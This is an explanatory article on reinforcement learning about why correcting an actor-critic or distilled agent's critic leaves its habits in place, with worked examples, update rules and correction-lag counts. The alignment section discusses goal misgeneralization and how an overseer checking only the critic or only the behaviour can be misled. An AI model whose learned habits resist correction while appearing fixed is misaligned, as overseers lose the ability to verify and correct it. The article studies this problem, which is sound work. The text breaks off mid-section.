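# Why a corrected critic may not change the habits of an actor-critic or distilled agent

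## Two stores: what the agent values and what it does

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring reward. Many agents use an actor-critic design, learning both a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The policy learns from the critic's estimates, so the two usually agree, but they can disagree when circumstances change. If an action stops leading to reward, the critic's estimate of it can fall while the policy keeps choosing it, because the agent doesn't use the critic when it chooses an action. How long this lasts depends on the learning rule, and it matters to anyone trying to change an agent's behavior by correcting its values.

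### The basic quantities

At each step the agent is in some situation, or state, *s*. It takes an action *a* and receives a numerical reward *r*. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

A critic comes in two kinds. A state-value critic estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect from a state onward if it keeps following its policy:

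V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. An action-value critic estimates the same total with the first action fixed:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The difference between them is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

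*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage averages to zero over the policy's own choices. If the policy takes one action nearly every time out of habit, that action's value is close to the average, so its advantage stays close to zero whether the action is good or bad.

An agent with only a state-value critic has no Q to subtract from. It uses the prediction error instead, the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows, minus the value the critic had predicted:

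δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes δ as a single-sample approximation to the advantage.

The policy needs a form too. A common one, the softmax, keeps a numerical preference h(s, a) for every action and turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(h(s, a)) / Σ exp(h(s, b)), with the sum running over all actions b

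Unlike values, which estimate reward, preferences affect the action probabilities only through their differences. Adding 1,000 to every preference in a state therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two actions, the difference between the preferences is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one action over the other.

### Choosing by value, choosing by stored policy

Some agents have no stored policy. A Q-learning agent looks up its action values and takes the action with the highest one. Murphy calls this policy "implicit", since it exists only through the table of action values. A table of state values would not be enough, because the agent would also need to know where each action leads. If a correction to the action values gives a different action the highest value in some state, the agent takes that action the next time it is in that state.

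Value-driven behavior can change quickly. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, on Atari video games. After a single update to the network, the top-ranked action changed in roughly 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Much of this change is not improvement, since the top-ranked action still changed in around 5% of states with each update late in training, when scores had stopped rising. The result shows that the behavior of value-driven agents closely follows their current estimates, but it is poor evidence that they correct themselves well.

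An actor-critic agent instead draws its actions from the stored policy. It uses the critic only during training, when the critic's estimates set the direction and size of each change to the policy's action preferences. Once training stops, an engineer could delete the critic without changing any of the agent's actions. However, Murphy notes that designers commonly build both parts into one neural network with two outputs. An update meant for the critic then also changes the layers that the policy uses, but there is no reason to expect this side effect to push the policy towards the better action.

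To distill a policy, the designer trains it to copy the choices of a planner, a search procedure or another model, and may then run it alone. The resulting agent may not even have a critic. If someone re-runs the planner under new conditions and gets a new answer, the distilled policy will keep using the old one until someone retrains it.

### The key and the door

Suppose a robot's job is to get into a room behind a locked door. It can fetch a key first, which earns a reward of 1.0, or go straight to the door, which earns nothing because the door won't open. After long training, its policy is to fetch the key 99% of the time. The building's manager then removes the lock and penalizes the detour, so fetching the key first now earns 0.5 and going straight to the door earns 1.0.

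To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats each trip as one choice between two routes. It assumes that an action-value critic's estimates already reflect the change but the policy has not yet adjusted.

| Route | Value before | Value after | Advantage before | Advantage after | Policy's probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key first | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.01 | −0.005 | 99% |
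| Straight to the door | 0 | 1.0 | −0.99 | +0.495 | 1% |

A robot that picks the route with the highest value goes straight to the door on its next trip. A robot that samples its route from a softmax over the values usually does the same. If it fetched the key 99% of the time under the old values, then with the same amount of randomness it fetches the key about 9% of the time under the new ones, without any retraining.

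The actor-critic robot still fetches the key on 99 trips in 100. Its policy favors the key by a preference gap of about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99), and correcting the critic does not change that gap. The robot averages 0.505 per trip when it could get 1.0.

The advantages in the table show why this is awkward to fix. Fetching the key is now the worse choice by a wide margin, but its advantage is only −0.005, because it is measured against the policy's average, which comes almost entirely from fetching the key. The other route has a large advantage, +0.495, but the robot takes it only once in a hundred trips.

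Even a correct state-value critic doesn't rank the two routes. It gives the starting point a single value, 0.505, which is the current policy's expected return from there.

### Correction lag, and two delays that resemble it

The robot's key-fetching is an instrumental habit, meaning a tendency stored in the policy to take a step that once served a rewarded end, whether or not it still does. It was already a habit while the locks were on, but it did no harm then. Revaluation is re-estimating the value of a means after the reward or the world has changed, and in the example the critic has completed it.

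The correction lag is the number of policy updates between the critic becoming right and the better action becoming the more likely one. For the robot, the lag ends when the preference gap has fallen from 4.6 to just below zero and the probability of going straight passes 50%. This threshold is a convention, and a robot that has only just crossed it still chooses the worse action on almost half its trips. Because the lag is counted in updates, not hours, an agent that is no longer trained never completes its correction, however long it runs. For a distilled policy with no critic, the count naturally starts when the planner or model it copies becomes right.

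The critic itself takes time to become accurate, which is a separate delay. Value estimates usually move by a fraction of the prediction error at each visit. If that fraction is a tenth, the estimate for fetching the key needs 38 key trips to fall from 1.0 to within 0.01 of its new value. The estimate for going straight may take far longer, since a critic that learns only from the robot's own trips updates that estimate only once in a hundred trips. Until the critic ranks the routes correctly, its errors can strengthen the habit. If the estimate for key-first has fallen to 0.5 but the estimate for going straight is still 0, key-first still has a positive advantage, and updates that use these estimates keep reinforcing it.

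Engineers can shorten the critic's delay. Murphy recommends giving the critic a higher learning rate than the actor, or more updates, so that its estimates reflect the current policy more accurately. TD3, one algorithm he describes, delays policy updates until the value function has stabilized. None of these methods removes the correction lag. Delaying policy updates gives the policy better estimates to learn from, but the same number of updates then takes longer.

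The other delay comes from distributed training, where many machines collect experience using copies of the policy that become outdated as a central learner updates the original. Engineers call this policy lag, which Honari and colleagues define as the mismatch between the policy that generates the data and the policy that the learner is updating. They split it into backward lag, which exists before a round of updates starts because the data came from older copies, and forward lag, which grows as the learner makes more updates on the same data.

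Engineers also count policy lag in updates, which can cause confusion here. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports experiments on language models in which the learner accepted only data from policies at most *k* updates old. A larger *k* slowed early learning. The remedy is largely scheduling. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which each machine finishes its current batch and then loads newer weights, which keeps the lag within bounds.

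Newer weights would not help the robot, because the newest copy of its policy fetches the key 99% of the time, just like the old ones. A robot that learns on a single machine, with no stale copies, can have the full correction lag. An agent can also have stale weights but no stored policy to correct. Schaul and colleagues ran a value-driven agent of this kind, which acted from an old copy of its value network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames of play. They noted that this delays the use of newly learned values, though they expected the delay itself to do little harm. The two delays interact because stale data slow the policy's learning, which can lengthen a correction already under way.

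### A means that looks like a goal

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, are interested in this because of how the robot looks to an observer. 99 times in 100, it competently walks past an unlocked door, fetches a key it has no use for and comes back, losing reward on the detour. An observer can't tell from this behavior alone whether the robot has a leftover habit or aims to get keys for their own sake, though the obvious description is that it wants keys.

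In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that keep their skills in new surroundings while appearing to pursue something other than the reward they trained on. One agent kept gathering keys long after they had stopped being useful. The researchers also proposed a formal test of whether a policy is goal-directed, which compares how well an agent's path is explained by agents that pursue some reward and by fixed policies that pursue nothing. In a small grid world, the test gave a path that reliably led to the goal's former location a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as for a path that reached the real goal. A policy that had memorized one route and got stuck scored about 0.07. By that standard, the robot in the example would very likely count as pursuing keys.

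Langosco and colleagues also found that a trained agent's actions can conflict with its critic's values. They trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The critic learned to assign its highest values to positions at the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not the coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the agent's actions had followed its critic, it should have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

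The CoinRun experiment shows that a trained policy need not do what its own critic rates highest. It does not measure correction lag, because the critic was itself wrong about what earned reward and the agent was not retrained on the altered levels. Langosco and colleagues add that a gap of this kind could cause failures even when the critic has learned the true values, as the robot's critic has.

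An overseer who checks only the critic or only the behavior can therefore be misled. The overseer may see that the critic assigns 1.0 to the open door and 0.5 to the key, and conclude that the problem is solved while the robot still heads for the key cupboard. From the behavior alone, the overseer may conclude that the robot has a lasting attachment to keys, when more training on the corrected reward might be enough to end it.

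## How a corrected value reaches the policy

More training on the corrected reward can end the robot's habit, but it changes the policy indirectly rather than copying the critic's estimates into it, and each step loses some information. The new reward first produces a prediction error, which changes the critic. Training then uses the critic's estimates to compute an advantage from the next reward for the action the robot just took, and adjusts the policy's action preferences according to that advantage.

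### The first trip after the change

Take a robot that has only a state-value critic. Before the manager removes the lock, the critic's estimate for the starting point is about 1.0 (exactly 0.99, since one trip in a hundred earns nothing). The robot then fetches the key as usual and receives 0.5. The trip ends there, so there is no later value to add, and the prediction error is

δ = r − V = 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5

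Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, a chapter that relates actor-critic learning to dopamine neurons, sets out an early rule in which this one number trains both parts of the agent. Write α for the critic's learning rate and β for the actor's. For a single choice like the robot's, the rule comes down to two updates:

V ← V + αδ

h(action taken) ← h(action taken) + βδ

The preferences for all other actions do not change. If α and β are both 0.1, the first trip lowers the critic's estimate from 1.0 to 0.95 and the preference for the key by 0.05, out of a gap of 4.6.

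The prediction error gives the size of the shortfall, which the rule assigns to the action the robot took, but no information about the other route. Barto contrasts this with supervised learning, where the error points towards the right answer. A reinforcement learner only gets a grade for what it did. Lowering the preference for the key makes going straight more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one. If there were nine other routes, the same −0.5 would raise the probabilities of all nine in proportion, including the worst.

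### What a single state value leaves out

Once the state-value critic settles at 0.505, its estimate reflects that the situation is worth about half what it was, but not which route is better. The estimate would have fallen by almost the same amount if the manager had cut the reward for every route to 0.5.

The critic changes even less if fetching the key keeps its value. Suppose the manager removes the lock, leaves the reward for fetching the key at 1.0 and offers 2.0 for going straight to the door. On the 99 trips in 100 when the robot still fetches the key, it receives almost exactly what the critic predicted. The prediction error is close to zero, so neither the critic nor the policy changes much. The error reaches about +1.0 only when the robot happens to go straight to the door. Until then the critic's predictions are essentially correct, because they estimate what the current policy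 earns.

Barto writes that learning stops only when the critic predicts every value correctly and the actor always produces the correct actions. This holds only if the actor keeps trying alternatives, because zero prediction errors alone don't guarantee correct actions. A robot that fetched the key on every trip would have no prediction errors left and would still be on the wrong route.

### What an action-value critic adds

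An action-value critic can rank the two routes, but whether the ranking affects behavior depends on what the agent does with it.

*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple Q-learning agent with an actor-critic agent whose critic is a running average of recent reward. The ATLAS system designs sequences of rewards to find out how an unknown agent learns. After 100 such experiments, it had recovered the correct internal structure of both agents in all eight runs, while random rewards took 1,000 experiments to do as well. So someone who controls the rewards can tell from an agent's behavior whether it has a separate policy, at least when the agent is this small.

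Giving the robot an action-value critic does not automatically give its policy the ranking. Many algorithms compute an advantage only for the action the agent took. On a key trip that advantage is −0.005, and the +0.495 for going straight stays in the critic, unused. A designer can instead update the preferences for all actions at once, changing each by

Δh(a) = β π(a) A(a)

For the robot, this update lowers the preference for the key by 0.00495β and raises the preference for going straight by the same amount. The gap between them therefore narrows by 0.0099β on every trip, whichever route the robot takes. However, the update multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, so the large advantage of going straight is reduced to a hundredth of its size.

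### Refreshing the critic under the early rule

Go back to the state-value critic and the early rule, and suppose for now that the robot makes only key trips. The first prediction error is −0.5. Each later one is smaller by a factor of 1 − α, because the critic has closed that fraction of the distance. There is a shortcut for adding them up. Every update changes the estimate by α times the prediction error, so all the prediction errors together must equal the total change in the estimate divided by α. The total push on the preference for the key is therefore

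β × (0.5 − 1.0) / α = −0.5β/α

With β = 0.1, a fast critic (α = 0.5) gives a total push of −0.1, which reduces the gap from 4.6 to 4.5, and the robot still fetches the key 98.9% of the time. A slow critic (α = 0.05) gives a total push of −1.0, which reduces the gap to 3.6, and the robot still fetches the key 97.3% of the time.

The slower critic helps more because its prediction errors last longer. The actor's learning rate would have to be more than nine times the critic's for this push to close the whole gap. Murphy advises giving the critic the higher rate, which shrinks the push under this rule.

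The push depends only on whether the old means has become better or worse than it was, not on how good the alternative is. If the manager had raised the reward for the key to 1.5 and offered 2.0 for going straight, the push would be +0.5β/α, and the habit would get stronger even though a better route was open.

Suppose an engineer replaces the critic with one that has the correct value for a key trip, 0.5. The next key trip earns 0.5, so the prediction error is zero and the policy does not change. It can then change only if the robot tries the other route. If the engineer instead installs 0.505, the exact average for the current policy, key trips alone can still lower the preference by a total of 0.005β/α, which is 0.01 with the slow critic's settings.

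If the engineer had frozen the critic at 1.0, every key trip would have lowered the preference for the key by 0.05, and the gap would have closed within 92 key trips. This works only because going straight earns exactly 1.0, which matches the frozen estimate. If the best route earned 0.8, both routes would keep earning less than the estimate, and the robot would settle into fetching the key on about 29% of its trips.

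### Refreshing the critic under the softmax-gradient rule

Modern policy-gradient methods generally follow the slope of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. For a softmax policy and a single choice, the update after taking action *a* is

h(a) ← h(a) + β(r − B)(1 − π(a))

h(c) ← h(c) − β(r − B)π(c), for every other action c

Here *B* is the baseline, which the rule subtracts from the reward. In an actor-critic agent, it is the critic's estimate, V. The new factor, 1 − π(a), is tiny for a habit because the policy almost always chooses that action. If the policy chooses the key 99% of the time, a bad trip to the key lowers the key's preference only a hundredth as much as the early rule would.

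To find the average update, weight each case by how often it happens. The baseline's contribution to the average change in h(a) is

−βB [ π(a)(1 − π(a)) − (1 − π(a))π(a) ] = 0

The baseline lowers an action's preference when the agent chooses that action and raises it by the same amount, on average, when the agent chooses something else. These effects cancel, leaving an average change of βπ(a)A(a), the same as in the all-actions update, where A(a) is the true advantage regardless of the critic's estimate. Under the early rule, the baseline doesn't cancel, so the average change is βπ(a)(Q(a) − V), where V is the critic's current estimate, right or wrong.

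The table applies both rules to the robot. Negative numbers mean that the preference gap is closing.

| Rule | Critic's estimate | Key trip (99%) | Straight trip (1%) | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rule | 1.0 (old) | −0.5β | 0 | −0.495β |
| Early rule | 0.505 (refreshed) | −0.005β | −0.495β | −0.0099β |
| Softmax-gradient | 1.0 (old) | −0.01β | 0 | −0.0099β |
| Softmax-gradient | 0.505 (refreshed) | −0.0001β | −0.98β | −0.0099β |

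Under the early rule, refreshing the critic makes the policy's correction 50 times slower on average, because it removes the push that came from the critic's error. A critic that is still learning would also lose that push, but more gradually. Under the softmax-gradient rule, refreshing the baseline changes only the noise, not the average speed.

A more accurate critic does not always make updates steadier, and in this example it makes them noisier. With the old critic, nearly every trip contributes a small part of the correction, but with the refreshed one, almost all of it comes from the one trip in a hundred when the robot goes straight. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for the baseline with the least noise. For the robot, that baseline is 0.995, almost exactly the outdated estimate. The match is partly a coincidence, because going straight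 now earns what the key used to.

Some agents can also lose a habit through forgetting. The actor-critic agent that Éltető and colleagues describe uses the softmax-gradient rule, but it also forgets 5% of every preference on each trial. Forgetting would shrink a gap of 4.6 by 0.23 per trip. Even under the old rewards, learning would restore only about 0.02 per trip on average, so this agent could never have held a 99% habit. Without forgetting, preferences do not change when the prediction error is zero.

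### The same average can lead to different places

The cancellation holds for one update from a given policy. Over many updates, the noise can matter a lot because each update changes which actions the agent samples next.

Chung and colleagues tested this on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. Their agent started with a habit of choosing the worthless action about 88% of the time and the best one less than 1% of the time. It learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so rarer actions get larger updates. The researchers compared two baselines with the same variance, one 0.5 above the least-noisy value and one 0.5 below it. With the low baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the 15 runs got stuck on the second-best action. With the high baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action,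 though sometimes more slowly. Some runs also got stuck with the least-noisy baseline, but none did when the baseline was the ordinary value function.

The sign of r − B determines whether the agent reinforces an action or moves away from it. Almost any reward exceeds a low baseline, so the agent reinforces whatever it just did, while a high baseline pushes it away from its recent choices.

For the robot, the effect of an outdated critic depends on whether rewards fell or rose. After a loss, the critic acts as a high baseline and helps weaken the habit. After a general improvement, such as to 1.5 for the key and 2.0 for going straight, it acts as a low baseline, so every key trip reinforces the habit. Refreshing the critic removes both effects.

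How serious the harm can be depends on the update rule. Earlier work had shown that an agent using natural policy gradient without a baseline has a positive chance of choosing worse actions forever. Mei and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that subtracting the policy's true value fixes this, given a suitably controlled learning rate. The probability of the best action then never sinks to zero, and the policy converges to that action with probability 1. They attribute this to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance, since the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. The danger seems smaller for the plain softmax-gradient rule. Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result in its favor for two actions, although in their experiments low baselines also made it commit early.

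The theorem assumes an exact value, so it is reassuring about a refreshed critic, but much less so about how long the correction will take. The bound on the remaining shortfall grows with 1/c², where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action ever has. The robot starts with a 1% probability of taking the best action, so that factor is at least 10,000. Actual learning may be much faster than this upper bound implies, but the bound gives no reason to expect a quick correction.

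### When the critic also supplies the target

So far the critic has served only as a baseline, because each trip was a single choice. In a longer task, the prediction error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which uses the critic twice. V(s) is still a baseline, so its effect on the policy update averages to zero. V(s′) estimates the reward the agent hasn't received yet. Because the next state depends on the action, an error in V(s′) changes the average update.

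The key trip can be treated as two undiscounted steps, first to the key cupboard and then to the door. Walking to the cupboard earns no immediate reward, so the policy's update at the starting point depends on the critic's estimate for the cupboard. If that estimate is still 1.0, the key route looks exactly as good as going straight, and the average push on the policy is zero. Once the estimate falls to 0.5, the average push becomes −0.0099β, as before. Under the softmax-gradient rule, the correction therefore starts when the estimate for the cupboard is refreshed, and refreshing the estimate for the starting point affects only the noise.

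A critic left to learn by itself corrects these estimates from the end of the task backwards. Barto describes a task that gives a reward only at the last step, where the prediction error first appears at the reward and moves to earlier steps over repeated trials. In a long task, a change in the reward can therefore take longest to affect the first decision. Replacing the critic outright avoids this delay, but the policy still takes time to change.

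Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Warm-Start Actor-Critic*, study agents that begin a new round of learning with a policy from earlier training, much as the robot does after the lock comes off. They compare the policy the agent ends up with to the one an ideal update would produce, which takes the best action according to the true values. They attribute one part of the difference to errors in the critic and the other to the actor's failure to reach the policy that is best under the critic's estimates. They list the limited number of gradient steps among the causes of such errors.

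A perfect refresh brings the critic's part of the error to zero. An ideal update would make the robot go straight to the door every time and earn 1.0 per trip, but after one ordinary update it still earns about 0.505. Almost all of the missing 0.495 is actor error. Wang and colleagues also prove that when errors are persistently biased, even an agent with a good starting policy can remain short of the best one. Once the robot's critic is right, its updates point towards the open door on average, so they don't have this bias, but they are very small.

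## How many updates the policy needs

Even if the critic has the exact value of every action, the policy still changes in small steps. The number of steps depends on the learning rule and on how rarely the policy takes the better action when the correction starts. The counts below assume such a critic and the exact all-actions update from the previous section. An agent that learns from sampled actions gets the same update on average, but it may never try the better action.

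### Two actions under the softmax gradient

Let *p* be the probability of the better action, *g* the difference in value between the two actions, and β the actor's learning rate. The better action has an advantage of g(1 − p), and the worse one has an advantage of −gp. Multiplying each by its action's probability gives pushes of equal size in opposite directions, so the log-odds of the better action rise with each update by

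2βg p(1 − p)

For the robot, with g = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this is the 0.0099β found earlier.

Rarity slows the policy a second time when the log-odds turn into a probability. A small rise in the log-odds raises *p* by p(1 − p) times as much, so *p* itself grows by about 2βg p²(1 − p)² per update. Adding up the updates from the starting probability to 50% gives the correction lag:

N ≈ [ 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) ] / (2βg)

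With β = 0.1, the robot needs about 1,082 updates. The formula treats learning as continuous, and counting whole updates instead adds only two or three to the total. When *p* is small, the term 1/p dominates, so a habit that makes the better action a tenth as likely lasts almost ten times as long.

Most of the lag passes with little visible change. The robot's probability of going straight takes about 514 updates to rise from 1% to 2%, but it rises from 10% to 50% in only the last 133. Someone who checks after 500 updates will find the robot still fetching the key on 98 trips in 100, and could easily conclude that the correction has failed. The formula is also symmetrical, so after reaching 50% the robot needs another 1,082 updates to go straight 99% of the time.

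Under the old rewards, the gap between the routes was 1.0. By the same formula, a robot that started from even odds would have taken about 541 updates to reach 99% and form the habit. Undoing the habit takes twice as long because the new gap is half the old one. A small improvement can therefore take far longer to learn than the habit it replaces.

*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2022) proves a general version of this for two actions with equal and opposite gaps. After *n* policy-gradient updates towards one action, the agent needs more than *n* updates in the other direction to return to where it started. If the learning rate shrinks with the square root of time, as it might in a long training run, the agent needs at least 3*n* − 4√*n* + 1. Undoing 10,000 updates would then take at least 29,601.

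They compared this with a cross-entropy update, which pushes the policy towards whichever action the critic ranks first, regardless of the size of the gap. With a learning rate of 0.1, this rule unlearns 10,000 updates in at most 78, and it would bring the robot to 50% in about 28. But when the critic is noisy, a small error in the values can flip the ranking and push the policy at full strength towards the wrong action. In randomly generated environments, cross-entropy updates performed worst of the rules they tested, unless the agent also learned from a large share of exploratory experience.

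### Mirror ascent

Natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the action, removes the factor that slows rare actions. In the exact case it is the same as mirror ascent, which multiplies every action's probability by exp(β × value) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The log-odds of the better action rise by βg with every update, however rare the action is, so the lag is

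N = ln((1 − p)/p) / (βg)

For the robot, this gives about 92 updates instead of 1,082. If the policy started at 0.1%, it would need about 138 instead of 10,128. Raising the learning rate of the softmax gradient can make up the difference in any one case, but the rate would have to be about 12 times higher for a policy that starts at 1% and 73 times higher for one that starts at 0.1%.

This comparison favors mirror ascent because it starts both rules from the same probability. Under the old rewards, a robot trained by mirror ascent would have reached a 99% habit in about 46 updates, and it needs 92 to reverse it, again twice as many. If the old training had lasted 10,000 updates, either rule would need about 20,000 to reverse it. The softmax gradient would have left the better route with a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Mirror ascent would have built a preference gap of 1,000, making the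 better route so unlikely that the robot would never try it in practice. Mirror ascent therefore corrects a habit of a given strength quickly, but it also builds much stronger habits if nothing stops it.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compared the softmax gradient with Hedge, an algorithm that amounts to mirror ascent in this setting, on a game whose payoffs changed partway through. The game was matching pennies, where the learner wins 1 if it matches the opponent's choice of heads or tails and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner saw the payoff of both actions in every round, so critic errors played no part. The researchers measured regret, which is the total reward of the best single action minus the learner's total. The softmax gradient's regret grew roughly with the square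 root of the number of rounds, even with its learning rate tuned separately for each game length. Hedge's regret was nearly constant.

However, a method with low regret can still be slow to switch. Hedge adds up each action's past payoffs, so after 40 rounds of heads it needs 40 rounds of tails before the totals are level. In a 100-round game, it starts to prefer tails only after round 80. Its regret stays low because its early winnings cancel its losses between rounds 40 and 80. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows the lag more clearly, in tests on a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 iterations. Hedge and a related method approached the first equilibrium quickly but slowed significantly after the payoffs changed, while a third method, which does not rely on averages over time, kept adapting.

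### Clipped updates

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as the standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models by reinforcement learning. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then uses it to update the policy several times. For each action in the batch, PPO tracks the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Once an update has pushed this ratio past a limit, usually 20% above or below 1, pushing it further in that direction no longer improves the objective.

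This limit is tightest for rare actions. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training language models, gives the example of an action with a probability of 1%, which can rise only to 1.2% in a round. For an action at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so it has no effect. *BandPO* (2026) states more generally that the largest allowed increase approaches zero as the action's probability does.

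If each round multiplied the probability of the better action by 1.2, the robot would need 22 rounds to pass 50%, or 35 if the probability started at 0.1%. The table lists the counts for g = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

| Better action starts at | Softmax gradient (updates) | Mirror ascent (updates) | PPO at 20% a round (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 | 44 | 9 |
| 1% | 1,082 | 92 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 10,128 | 138 | 35 |
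| 0.01% | 100,174 | 184 | 47 |

The last column is in rounds, each of which contains several updates. The *DAPO* system makes 16 updates per round, so 22 rounds would be 352 updates.

The PPO figures are also rough because clipping is not a strict limit. It stops pushing an action's probability only after the ratio has passed the clipping threshold, so one large update can go well beyond it. Clipping also applies only to actions in the batch, and an action's probability can rise because another's falls. Qi and colleagues point out that an action can drop from 99% to 80% in a single round without triggering the clip, since the ratio is 0.808. With only two actions, the better one would then rise from 1% to 20%. If the habitual action's probability fell by a fifth every round, the better action would pass 50% in four rounds.

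The real count can also be higher than 22, because the push may be too weak to reach the limit. The robot's key trips have an advantage of only −0.005, and a batch with no straight trips provides no stronger signal.

Engineers have tried looser limits. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, which would cut the rough counts from 22 and 35 rounds to 16 and 26. Qi and colleagues replace the ratio with a measure of how much probability moves. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) uses a version that lets an action's probability change by the same absolute amount whether the action is rare or common. If that amount were 0.1, the limit would let the better action pass 50% in five rounds from either 1% or 0.1%. The looser limit does not strengthen the push toward that action, because the push still depends on how often the policy takes it.

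### How worse actions protect a habit

With two actions, every exact update moves the policy in the right direction, but with three or more, an update can strengthen the habit even when the critic is perfect.

Suppose the robot also has a third route, through a window that turns out to be sealed, and the manager penalizes the key detour only lightly. The table shows one exact update.

| Route | Probability | Value | Advantage | Change in preference |
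|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key first | 95% | 0.9 | +0.035 | +0.03325β |
| Straight to the door | 1% | 1.0 | +0.135 | +0.00135β |
| Window | 4% | 0 | −0.865 | −0.0346β |

The failed window trips lower the robot's average to 0.865, so fetching the key is better than average. Going straight has a larger advantage, but the update multiplies that advantage by the probability of going straight, which is only 1%, so the preference for the key grows about 25 times as fast. At β = 0.1, the probability of going straight falls for more than 10,000 updates, from 1% to about 0.2%, while the probability of fetching the key rises above 99%. The probability of going straight recovers only when the window trips are too rare to add much to the key's advantage.

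Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give a condition for three actions. Near a policy that almost always takes the second-best action, the best one gains on it only if

π(best) / π(worst) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards in descending order. The robot would have to go straight 4.5 times as often as it tries the window, and it does so only a quarter as often. The smaller the improvement on offer, the harder the condition is to meet.

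One experiment used exact updates with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a learning rate of 0.4 and two starting policies. Both policies took the worst action 94% of the time. The first took the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it came close to the optimal policy within 100 iterations. The second took the best action 1% of the time and the second-best 5%. It moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape from it. The original habit was equally strong in both cases, so the lag also depends on how the policy divides the remaining 6% between the other two actions.

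Hennes and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a third option to matching pennies, which was to forfeit the round. The softmax gradient's regret then grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. While heads was winning, two losing actions instead of one held down the average payoff, so the preference for heads grew faster than it could later shrink.

Mirror ascent avoids this problem because the odds between two actions depend only on the values of those two actions. In the three-route example, going straight would overtake fetching the key after about 455 updates, regardless of what happened to the window route.

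### Chains of decisions

In a task with several steps, even a perfect critic can give the highest value to the wrong first step, because it estimates the reward the current policy will get. If the robot has a bad habit at the end of a route, the critic is correct to give the start of that route a lower value until the habit changes. The policy therefore has to correct its decisions in order, starting with the last.

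Laroche and Tachet des Combes construct an artificial chain of two-way decisions, in which each decision gets the right learning signal only after the next one has changed. Until then, policy gradient keeps reinforcing the wrong action, which leaves more to undo later. It needs at least 2^(n−1) updates to correct the first of *n* decisions, or at least 512 for ten decisions. They acknowledge that the example makes the problem look worse than it is, partly because the values have to be designed to produce it. In their tests on a more ordinary chain, where the agent could leave early for a smaller reward, policy gradient was still much slower than the cross-entropy rules.

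Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved a far worse result. They constructed a task with at most three actions per state and gave the agent exact gradients, an even choice between actions at the start and an equal chance of beginning in any state. The number of updates it needs to get reasonably close to the best policy is at least

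(1/β) × |S|^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor and *c* is a constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) measures roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and it appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The delay compounds along the chain because each main state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. If one state needed 1,000 updates, the state two places later would need more than 30,000, and the one two places after that more than 5 million. Natural policy gradient has an upper bound on updates that does not grow with the number of states and is only polynomial in 1/(1 − γ), so the difficulty comes from the softmax gradient as well as the task. Li and colleagues built their task to be hard, so the result does not imply that ordinary tasks take anywhere near this long. It does show that exact values and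 an even start do not guarantee that the policy will learn in reasonable time.

### Gating the update

One way to remove the trap is to give less weight to failures that the policy already avoids. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, multiplies each action's term in the update by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on "delight", the action's advantage times its surprisal, −ln π(a), which is large for rare actions:

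gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−delight/η))

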